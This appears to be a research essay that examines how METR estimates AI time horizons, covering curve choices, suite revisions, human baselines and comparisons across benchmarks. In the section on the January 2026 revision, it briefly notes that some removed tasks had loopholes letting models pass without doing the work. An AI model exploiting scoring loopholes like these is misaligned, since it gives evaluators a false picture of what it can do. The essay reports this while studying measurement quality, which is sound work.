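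METR demonstrated the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, its top-scoring model at the time. Barry changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and fitted the curve again. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

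Among the models tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop. Its horizon was close to the upper limit of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there were few failures on very long tasks to constrain the right-hand side of the curve. For a model in that position, the reported horizon depends partly on how often it fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. This is a weakness in a measure of ability, and it affects the models that people use to judge whether progress is speeding up.

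### Eleven other curves

Barry then replaced the standard curve with 11 alternatives, most of them meant to be less sensitive to failures on easy tasks.

| Alternative | What changes |
|---|---|
| Logistic, fixed slope | All models share one slope |
| Logistic with a ceiling | Success can never exceed 99.5% |
| Beta-binomial with a ceiling | Repeated runs of one task may also succeed or fail together |
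| Cauchy | The tails are much thicker, so failures on easy tasks are less surprising |
| Weibull | Failure follows a formula from survival statistics |
| Logistic, least squares | The fit minimises squared errors, which limits the cost of a surprise |
| Cauchy, least squares | Thick tails and squared errors together |
| Local regression (LOESS) | Separate straight lines fit tasks of similar length |
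| Monotone spline | A smooth falling curve replaces the fixed formula |
| Isotonic regression | Success must not rise with task length |
| Rolling average | Each point averages tasks within a factor of two in length |

For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. Estimates for most other models varied less. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for the same model as 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range that comes from sampling tasks and runs. Barry concluded that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of method, which is clearly right for the horizon of one model. He also found that noise in the human times and removing public tasks could each change the result about as much as the choice of curve.

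The comparison is more even for the trend. Much of the sampling error is shared by all models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every horizon, and this shared error mostly cancels out of the slope. The curve fits also shifted recent models' horizons systematically from the published values, mostly lowering the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raising the 80% horizon, by up to 100%.

As a rough upper estimate of the effect on a forecast, suppose again that horizons double every 121 days for 1,000 days and that the line ends at 12 hours. The line then reaches 167 hours, a working month, about 15 months later. If another curve lowers the line's newest end by 35%, to 7.8 hours, and leaves its oldest end unchanged, the doubling time becomes 131 days and the wait becomes 19 months. That four-month difference is noticeable, but most readers of such a forecast would not change their plans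 over it.

### One slope for all models

Barry used cross-validation to compare the curves. For each pair of a model and a task family, he fitted each curve without that model's attempts on the family and then predicted their results. He left out whole families because the model's results on similar tasks would have revealed too much about the results he was predicting.

The logistic curve with one shared slope predicted best by both squared error and likelihood. The standard logistic, the Weibull and local regression followed, with similar results to one another. Barry had first moved each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and predictions kept improving as he moved them closer, until all the slopes were equal. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. METR had also used a shared slope in its comparison of domains, where it had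 to because some benchmarks provided only an overall score.

If every model's curve has the same slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the doubling time is identical at every threshold. The version of METR's curve that predicts best uses a shared slope, so it assumes the agreement between thresholds that the doubling times of 207 and 204 days seemed to demonstrate.

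Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed Barry's result on 228 tasks and 26 models. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They then improved on the shared-slope fit by also dropping the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Instead, they fitted one flexible curve for all models to convert human time into difficulty. METR had tried splines without success, and Nguyen and Fithian thought this was probably because it fitted a separate spline for each model.

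The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, because 30-minute tasks in METR's suite are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. The new curve mainly changes the estimates for models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie between about 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

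On all 12 measures, the flexible curve has the better average score, though for most individual models its advantage is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their statistical model also gives each AI model an ability score with no time unit. When they rescaled those scores to fit METR's chart, the match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996) and visibly closer than the match with their own time horizons. METR's points may therefore track general ability on these tasks better than a length of time. That would make the straight trend a more credible record of progress but a less credible forecast of when models will handle month-long tasks, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond 30 hours.

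### A typical task or a random task

"80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean 80% success on a task of average difficulty for that length, which gives the typical horizon, or 80% success on a task drawn at random from all one-hour tasks, which gives the marginal horizon.

Suppose that tasks of one length come in three equally common kinds, and that a model has an 80% chance of success on the middle kind. The log-odds of success are 3 higher on the easy kind and 3 lower on the hard kind. The model's chances are then 99%, 80% and 17%, which average 65%. The easy tasks can add at most 20 percentage points to the middle chance because success cannot exceed 100%, while the hard ones lower it by 63. If the middle chance is 50%, the others are 95% and 5%, and the average is still 50%. The two definitions therefore agree at 50% but differ at 80%, where the marginal horizon is shorter.

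In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted a statistical model in which task difficulty varies around a straight line in the logarithm of human completion time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR had published 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR was in effect reporting typical horizons and so overstated 80% performance about tenfold.

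Kwa replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. The fit at one hour uses all runs on all tasks of that length, including hard ones, and METR never calculates the average difficulty that it could use to get a typical horizon. Barry agreed. When tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, the pooled success rate falls more gradually with length, so the fitted logistic curve is flatter. Moss then withdrew his claim that METR's figure was a typical horizon, but he did not accept that it was a marginal one and thought it might be neither. In his view, a marginal horizon requires averaging explicitly over the spread of difficulty.

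Barry also built a Bayesian model using the marginal definition. His 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were about a tenth of METR's. Barry suspected the gap between his results and Moss's came from tasks whose lengths METR estimated without a successful human attempt. Moss treated errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty, while Barry handled such tasks separately.

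METR's staff have the stronger argument. A curve fitted to pooled results estimates the average success rate at each length, which is the quantity used in the marginal definition, even if the logistic shape fits imperfectly. Gulyas's isotonic curves are a useful check because they also follow the pooled success rate but assume no formula. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 22 minutes and Opus 4.5's at an hour and a half, compared with Moss's marginal horizon of about 5 minutes. If models failed more than a fifth of tasks as short as Moss's horizons imply, these curves should have shown it. The tenfold gap probably comes mostly from Moss's assumptions about how difficulty varies.

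The choice of definition affects forecasts mainly by shifting the level of the horizon. In Moss's exponential version, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 under the typical definition and in October 2030 under the marginal one. The marginal definition makes the horizon more than ten times shorter, which delays the forecast date by 20 months.

### Human reliability as the threshold

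People also succeed less often on longer tasks. A logistic curve fitted to the attempts of METR's paid professionals puts their success rate at 22% on 16-hour tasks and, if extended, at about 3% on month-long tasks. A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, argues that requiring a 50% success rate from an AI model on such long tasks holds it to a standard that people would not meet. The post proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task at which the model is still more reliable than those professionals.

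Let x be the base-2 logarithm of task length in minutes. The log-odds of success are a − b·x for the model and A − B·x for the humans, and the two lines cross at

x = (a − A) / (b − B)

AI models' success rates have mostly started higher than the professionals' and fallen faster as tasks got longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the professionals. GPT-5 was more reliable up to about four and a half hours, where the two curves crossed, and the professionals were more reliable on longer tasks. Measured by this crossing point, the horizon of leading models doubled every 1.9 months, while their 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

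The new threshold can also change the shape of the trend, because the difference between the slopes is in the denominator of x. If that difference halves and nothing else changes, x doubles, which squares the horizon in minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's human-relative horizon of 440 minutes would then be 193,600 minutes, or 134 days. If the slopes of AI models approach the human slope at a steady pace, the horizon becomes infinite on the date when the slopes match. The 50% horizon becomes infinite only if success stops falling with task length.

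A hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, received 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon in a comparison that penalised extra parameters. For the 50% horizon, the exponential was slightly ahead with 55%. The author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and warned that the result was sensitive to which models were included.

The result for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how unstable the measure is. Its slope was 0.40 and the humans' was 0.38, which gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The author advised against taking the number literally and recalculated it with a hypothetical human baseline of 50% success on 16-hour tasks. That gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39. METR already thought its pay scheme had made its human success rates too low, so the choice between the two baselines matters.

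A slope close to the human one is also ambiguous, because failures on short tasks flatten the curve, and a model can therefore approach the human slope partly by getting worse at easy work. Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than the GPT-5 models on short tasks. The author also used slopes from before METR removed its penalty on steep curves. In the comments, a critic listed the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons for a dozen OpenAI models and saw no consistent trend. The author replied that a regression on METR's slopes showed a trend for OpenAI's models, with a p-value of about 0.04. Comparing models with people is reasonable, but these data are too weak to support a date on which the horizon becomes infinite.

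### Failure rates within a task

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The probability of success, P = 2^(−t/h), then falls exponentially with task length t, and the 50% horizon h is a half-life. Because h is the only parameter, it determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of h, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of h. Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as the logistic.

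Hamilton (2026) tried the Weibull curve, P = exp(−(t/s)^k), which allows the risk of failure to change during a task. A k of 1 means constant risk, and a lower k means the risk falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at 0.37. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven.

These results persuaded Toby Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He also noted that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. If horizons double every 207 days, they take about two and a half years to grow 20-fold. Because the data don't show which curve is right, this gap is a further reason to distrust any 99% horizon calculated from METR's current suite.

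Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a time-horizon curve cannot be used to tell whether the risk of failure really falls during a task. Suppose each task has a constant risk per minute, but some tasks are riskier than others. Successes at long lengths then come mostly from the low-risk tasks, so the average success rate falls ever more slowly, as if the risk were declining. Zhao proved that every logistic curve with a natural-log slope of 1 or less can arise from such a mixture. If the slope is below 1, as METR's average is, the same curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

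Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs of the same task were all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent and had the standard curve's success rates, about 60% of the sets would be unanimous. This agreement suggests large differences between tasks of the same length. Zhao used it to separate those differences from changes in the risk of failure within a task, by comparing how often one run succeeds with how often two runs both succeed.

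No model showed clear evidence of falling risk. The comparison suggested rising risk for the five leading models on METR's original suite, but on the larger suite that result did not hold when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. This assumption can't be tested with METR's data because each task appears at only one length. Testing it would require running models repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

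## Repeating the measurement on different tasks

Refitting METR's results with a different success-rate curve lowers a recent model's 50% horizon by about a third at most. Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. In January 2026, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with a 228-task version, Time Horizon 1.1, and remeasured many of the same models.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, leaving 102 of the new total of 228 unchanged. The additions were HCAST tasks that had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. Most of the removed or updated tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The additional long tasks narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. The upper limit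 of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate.

### A steeper line through the same models

For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, a fall of 21%. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time, so it rose by 26% (165.3/130.8 = 1.26). METR described the change as 20% more rapid progress, but that figure is approximately the fall in doubling time, not the rise in growth rate. Horizons grew 4.6-fold a year on the old suite and 6.9-fold a year on the new one.

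The line became steeper because the estimates for old models fell while those for new models rose.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

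GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 61 times as long on the new one.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so its two trends since 2023 come from slightly different sets of models. That difference does not explain the change, because a straight-line fit to just the six models in the table gives a doubling time of 172 days on the old suite and 137 on the new one, again a 26% rise in the growth rate.

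The new doubling time is just inside the old suite's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR also pointed out that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas its two suites share 155 tasks, counting the updated ones. A shift almost to the edge of the interval is more surprising when two-thirds of the tasks are the same.

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that the trend holds across different tasks, because METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Both long-term trends use the same old estimates for those three models, which keeps the early part of the two trend lines similar.

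The large falls in GPT-4's horizon may reflect only a small change in its measured ability. On both suites, both versions have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with the time humans need. A slightly lower success rate can therefore shorten the horizon a great deal. A trend that starts in 2023 begins in this range, where human time predicts difficulty least well.

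Extended from Opus 4.5, the old suite's trend reaches a horizon of one working month after 2.3 years, and the new suite's trend reaches it after 1.8 years. Less than one month of that six-month difference comes from Opus 4.5's longer horizon on the new suite, and the rest comes from the new trend's steeper slope. By comparison, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how human completion times were treated, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

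Some readers took the revision for a bigger change than it was. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, compared a new growth rate of ten-fold a year with METR's earlier 3.3-fold. But 3.3-fold was the rate since 2019, which stayed almost unchanged under the new suite. The ten-fold rate covers a more recent period, so the comparison combines the effect of the new tasks with the effect of a different fit window.

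### How much of the change came from the software

To separate the effect of the move from Vivaria to Inspect from that of the new tasks, METR ran three models in all four combinations of software and tasks. Their 50% horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
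| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The slope depends on the ratio of newer models' horizons to older models' horizons. With the old tasks and old software, o3's horizon was 10 times GPT-4o's. New software alone raised the ratio to 13, new tasks alone raised it to 19, and both together raised it to 24. On a logarithmic scale, the tasks account for about three-quarters of the increase. This split is rough because METR rounded the new-suite figures to whole minutes and every estimate has a wide interval.

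METR's view that the software mattered less than the tasks fits o3 better than GPT-4o, whose horizon fell by about a third when only the software changed. But the software cannot explain the 35% fall for the first GPT-4, because METR had run that model on the new tasks in Vivaria before the model was withdrawn.

METR also compared the two systems task by task, using the old suite. Average scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. METR examined the outliers and found no systematic pattern. So the software can affect a particular model's results a good deal without favouring an identifiable kind of task.

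### Two estimates of one thing, or of two things

METR explained the faster trend by saying that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it called a natural consequence of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. METR added the HCAST tasks that had become ready, and nothing suggests that it picked them to make progress look faster. The revision is therefore an arbitrary choice that adds uncertainty without an obvious bias in either direction.

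METR accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better suite. On that view, the doubling times of 165 and 131 days are both correct, but they measure slightly different things. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how models perform on a particular suite, but a forecaster usually wants to know about a kind of work, such as AI research, and has to decide which suite resembles it more closely. METR's original paper described its tasks as capturing skills required for research or software engineering, a description that fits both suites equally well. Until someone defines the target more narrowly, a forecaster should treat the gap between the two doubling times as uncertainty about the trend.

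### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete almost every task in it. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published results from a further revision, Time Horizon 2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than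 at coding.

One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation. METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results show a weakness in current models, but not how quickly it is shrinking. If every model fails at designing evaluations, there is no difference between old and new models from which to calculate a doubling time. A model that never succeeds at such tasks also has no measurable 50% horizon on them. Trend lines therefore tend to leave out kinds of work at which models always fail, or to include them only once models begin to succeed. The scores for philosophical arguments are easier to follow over time because a model can do better or worse without passing or failing outright.

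Open-ended tasks also require someone to judge whether an evaluation is useful, which automatic scoring had avoided. Another group of researchers might apply a lower standard than METR's staff did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, nevertheless welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### When a handful of tasks decides the result

In a suite of 228 tasks, only some affect the estimate for any one model. A leading model passes nearly all the short tasks, so its horizon depends mostly on the long ones.

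In a METR note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry recalculated models' time horizons without the 34 of 228 tasks that are public, which models might have seen in training. The excluded tasks include all five from RE-Bench. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the fall came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of the five tasks.

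| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solve coding contests with a small model, in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict results with a small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Training on the public tasks could have produced such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench. In RE-Bench tasks, a model has to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimisation tasks. Barry suspected that the result mainly showed how much a few tasks can matter. This seems right, and it means that Opus 4.6's horizon depends heavily on how many optimisation problems the suite includes.

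The 40% matters because many people took Opus 4.6 as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee reported that its estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. Most models' horizons stayed roughly the same without the public tasks. If GPT-5.2's also stays at about six hours, Opus 4.6's horizon is only about 1.2 times as long. METR's David Rein warned at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

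Shashwat Goel had raised a similar concern about the previous year's rankings. In *How to game the METR plot*, Goel counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that decided which model led in 2025. The Decoder later cited this critique and wrote that METR's test "only covers 14 samples", although the whole suite is larger. Goel's concern is still serious. If 14 tasks are spread evenly over two doublings of length, such as from one hour to four, each doubling contains seven tasks. A model that solves one more task then lengthens its horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. Solving three more would lengthen it by about a third.

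Goel also argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, because a new model that solves one more task will continue the line. This is partly right, because METR's task lengths are spread over a logarithmic scale, so each additional task solved multiplies the horizon by a similar factor. If models solve additional tasks at a steady pace, the horizon will grow exponentially. A suite with differently spaced tasks could produce a trend with a different shape.

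However, the pace depends on how quickly developers improve their models. If they had taken twice as long to produce each model that solved one more task, the doubling time would have been twice as long. Goel's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the line is straight than to doubt that progress is rapid.

### SWE-bench Verified and two kinds of programmer

When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. The horizon grew about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified even though both sets test programming.

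Differences in how the human times were obtained may explain much of the gap. METR noted that, for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had asked annotators to estimate how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code. METR's own timings come from people who were new to each task. Familiarity with the code saves a larger share of the time on a small fix than on a large one.

For example, suppose a newcomer needs 30 minutes to understand the code before starting a fix. A fix that takes 5 minutes for an engineer who knows the code then takes the newcomer 35 minutes, and a 4-hour fix takes 4.5 hours. If a series of models progresses from the small fix to the large one, its horizon grows 48-fold when measured by the first engineer's times, but less than eight-fold when measured by the newcomer's. That is 5.6 doublings versus 2.9, so the doubling times would differ by a factor of almost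 two for the same models and fixes.

This example, which uses invented numbers, shows why a second benchmark may not reproduce a doubling time even when the models improve equally fast on both. It does not prove that familiarity caused the difference.

### Horizons in other domains

METR compared domains using nine existing benchmarks that allowed some estimate of how long the tasks take humans and had public scores for many leading models. Most tests of science questions, contest mathematics and programming gave horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more that doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group.

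Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but they grew at a similar rate. One possible reason they were so short is that models often clicked in the wrong place, which makes even a short task difficult.

Progress in self-driving was much slower. Tesla's driver-assistance system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

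*WeirdML time horizons* measured another set of machine-learning tasks and found a doubling time of about five months. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for a 2023 version of GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's figures for comparable models are 3.5 minutes and 12 hours. The growth rates are fairly close, but the WeirdML horizon is about seven times METR's for the earlier model and about three times for the later one. Language models estimated how long all the WeirdML tasks would take humans, and the paper advises treating the results with great caution.

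| Task set | Source of the lengths | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' estimates | about 70 days | 37-fold |
| Practice papers for AIME, a US mathematics contest | Time a candidate should allow | about 3 months | 16-fold |
| METR's 228 tasks, since 2023 | Timed attempts and estimates | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| WeirdML | Language models' estimates | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
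| METR's 170 tasks, since 2023 | Timed attempts and estimates | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Tesla self-driving | A separate method for driving data | about 20 months | 1.5-fold |

The rows cover different periods and models, so not all of this variation comes from the tasks. Still, changing the success threshold or the success-rate curve produced far less variation.

For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR used the average slope from its own suite and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this estimate was usually within 25% of the full calculation. This supports another of Goel's points, that a model's horizon carries little information beyond its overall accuracy.

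The shortcut worked less well on other benchmarks. METR compared approximate and detailed results for AIME, GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench, and the approximate results showed faster growth on all three. On LiveCodeBench, success falls steeply with task length, so a small increase in the horizon raises the score a lot. The shortcut assumed a gentler fall, so it overestimated how much the horizon had grown when scores rose. For AIME, the approximate data probably made growth look faster because they lacked models from early 2024.

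METR also excluded from its main analysis benchmarks on which human time barely predicts difficulty. It dropped a benchmark if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This rule excluded video tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A horizon extrapolated from those scores would exceed 1,000 minutes, but it would reflect the nature of the questions more than the model's ability to handle long tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and o1's success rate.

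The exclusion rule is sensible, because a horizon means little where task length and difficulty are unrelated. But the benchmarks in the comparison agree partly because METR kept only those on which its method works.

### Messier tasks within the suite

Real work is often less tidy than a benchmark, so Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for messiness, using 16 properties such as limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of these tasks.

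This is the best evidence from within the suite that tidiness affects the level of the horizon more than its growth. The evidence is limited because the messier half contains only tasks that a program can score. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when people judged a model's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

A later analysis, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, looked for other features that make some of METR's tasks unusually hard for models. The author listed the features before testing them, which prevents a search for ones that fit by chance. The only feature with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether a task can be solved with known approaches alone, and that effect was barely significant on one of the measures. The author still believed that models are much better at some kinds of work than others,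 and suspected that METR's tasks were too alike to show this. The tasks are automatically scored software problems, so results on them cannot establish how well models will do on other kinds of work.

### Why agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence

Growth rates are similar in programming, mathematics and computer use, which may support METR's trend, but Nathan Witkin doubts that the trend means much. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too contrived to show whether AI could replace knowledge workers. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and they rarely require using a scarce resource sparingly or penalize a single mistake. Witkin takes this list from METR's own paper and credits METR with being open about it, but thinks that people still read too much into the chart.

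METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. In response to the concern that its tasks are too narrow, METR argues that other domains show similar exponential trends at different levels. This is a good reply to the suspicion that METR happened to choose a few unusual software problems, but a weaker one to Witkin's objection, because nearly all the other domains are also benchmarks and share many of the features Witkin criticises.

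Shared errors weaken agreement between benchmarks just as they do between specifications. If K benchmarks each estimate the logarithm of the same doubling time with a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If K benchmarks had independent errors, each with variance σ², the variance of their average would be σ²/K. If every pair of errors instead has correlation ρ, the average is only as precise as one from K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent benchmarks. With ρ at 0.5, nine benchmarks are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think the true correlation is high.

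One reason is that the benchmarks test many of the same models. Another is that a program can check the answers, which makes the tasks suitable for reinforcement learning, where a model practises and is rewarded for correct results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have used this training most. It found none on a version of WeirdML that gives models no external tools, although that series had only about a year of data from before the speed-up. Rapid progress in training on checkable problems could therefore raise scores on many benchmarks at once while improving performance on other work much less.

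Benchmark builders' choices are another influence that different benchmarks share. METR itself noted that builders may choose domains where they expect progress soon, and that cheap, easily scored tasks are also easy to improve on. Ramez Naam makes the same complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

Self-driving was the only domain in METR's comparison that did not come from a benchmark, so it alone avoids the benchmarks' main weakness. It also improved the most slowly. This single case cannot show that real work generally improves more slowly than benchmark scores, especially since driving depends on different models, sensors and safety demands.

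## Studies of how long the tasks take people

A time horizon is a length of human working time, so it depends on whom METR timed and how it turned their times into one length per task. If METR had timed other people or converted their times differently, the same test results would have given different horizons.

### The people METR timed

For the 2025 paper, METR collected more than 800 human baselines totaling 2,529 hours. Contractors attempted the HCAST tasks in the same computing environment as the models, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

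Contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could on each RE-Bench task, so the eight-hour length is a time limit rather than a measurement of how long the task takes. METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

METR's employees did the tasks that take 30 seconds or less, using a web app that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions. The usual set-up adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which would be longer than a two-second task itself.

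The human times recorded for HCAST tasks include reading the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 10-minute task may therefore contain 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of actual work. This may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute ones, since human times for tasks this short partly depend on how long the instructions are.

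### Tasks without a measured time

If nobody finished a task, or nobody tried, a METR researcher estimated how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. The researcher could look at similar tasks that people had finished, or at trial runs that did not follow the timing rules.

Kwa and colleagues used estimated rather than measured times for 21 tasks in the original suite. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the tasks in the 228-task suite, or about 66. Estimates are much more common among tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of that length in the original suite and 5 of the 31 in the January 2026 version.

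In that revision, METR also changed the human completion times for 26 of the tasks it kept, and for 13 of them it changed nothing else. Some of the difference between the two suites' trends may therefore come from these changed times.

The horizons of leading models depend mostly on long tasks, and so on estimates of how long those tasks take people. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa relayed a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if it systematically over- or underestimates these times. Newsroom America reported that the tasks METR added in November 2026 have much longer estimated times, so the problem has probably grown.

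### Whose hour?

METR also tested how much the times depend on familiarity with the work. It took five issues (reported bugs or requested changes) from one of its own code repositories. The repository's maintainers fixed them as part of their normal work, and METR had contractors attempt them too. Maintainers then scored the contractors' fixes from 0 to 1, where 0.75 meant acceptable with small blemishes and 0.25 meant the fix still needed changes.

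Four comparisons came out of this:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting step fails with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| A bootstrap does not reweight its runs | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Part of a two-part issue (slightly altered) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| Ten files need simple comments | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

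Kwa and colleagues reported that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. They also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues and found that contractor times predicted the models' success better than maintainer times did. Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models never managed it in about 30 runs. Those failures would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one.

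An "hour" on METR's chart is therefore an hour for someone new to the project. On its methods page, METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. On issues like these four, a contractor's hour equals about 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. The gap should be smaller on METR's suite because its tasks need little background knowledge. METR still thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would take.

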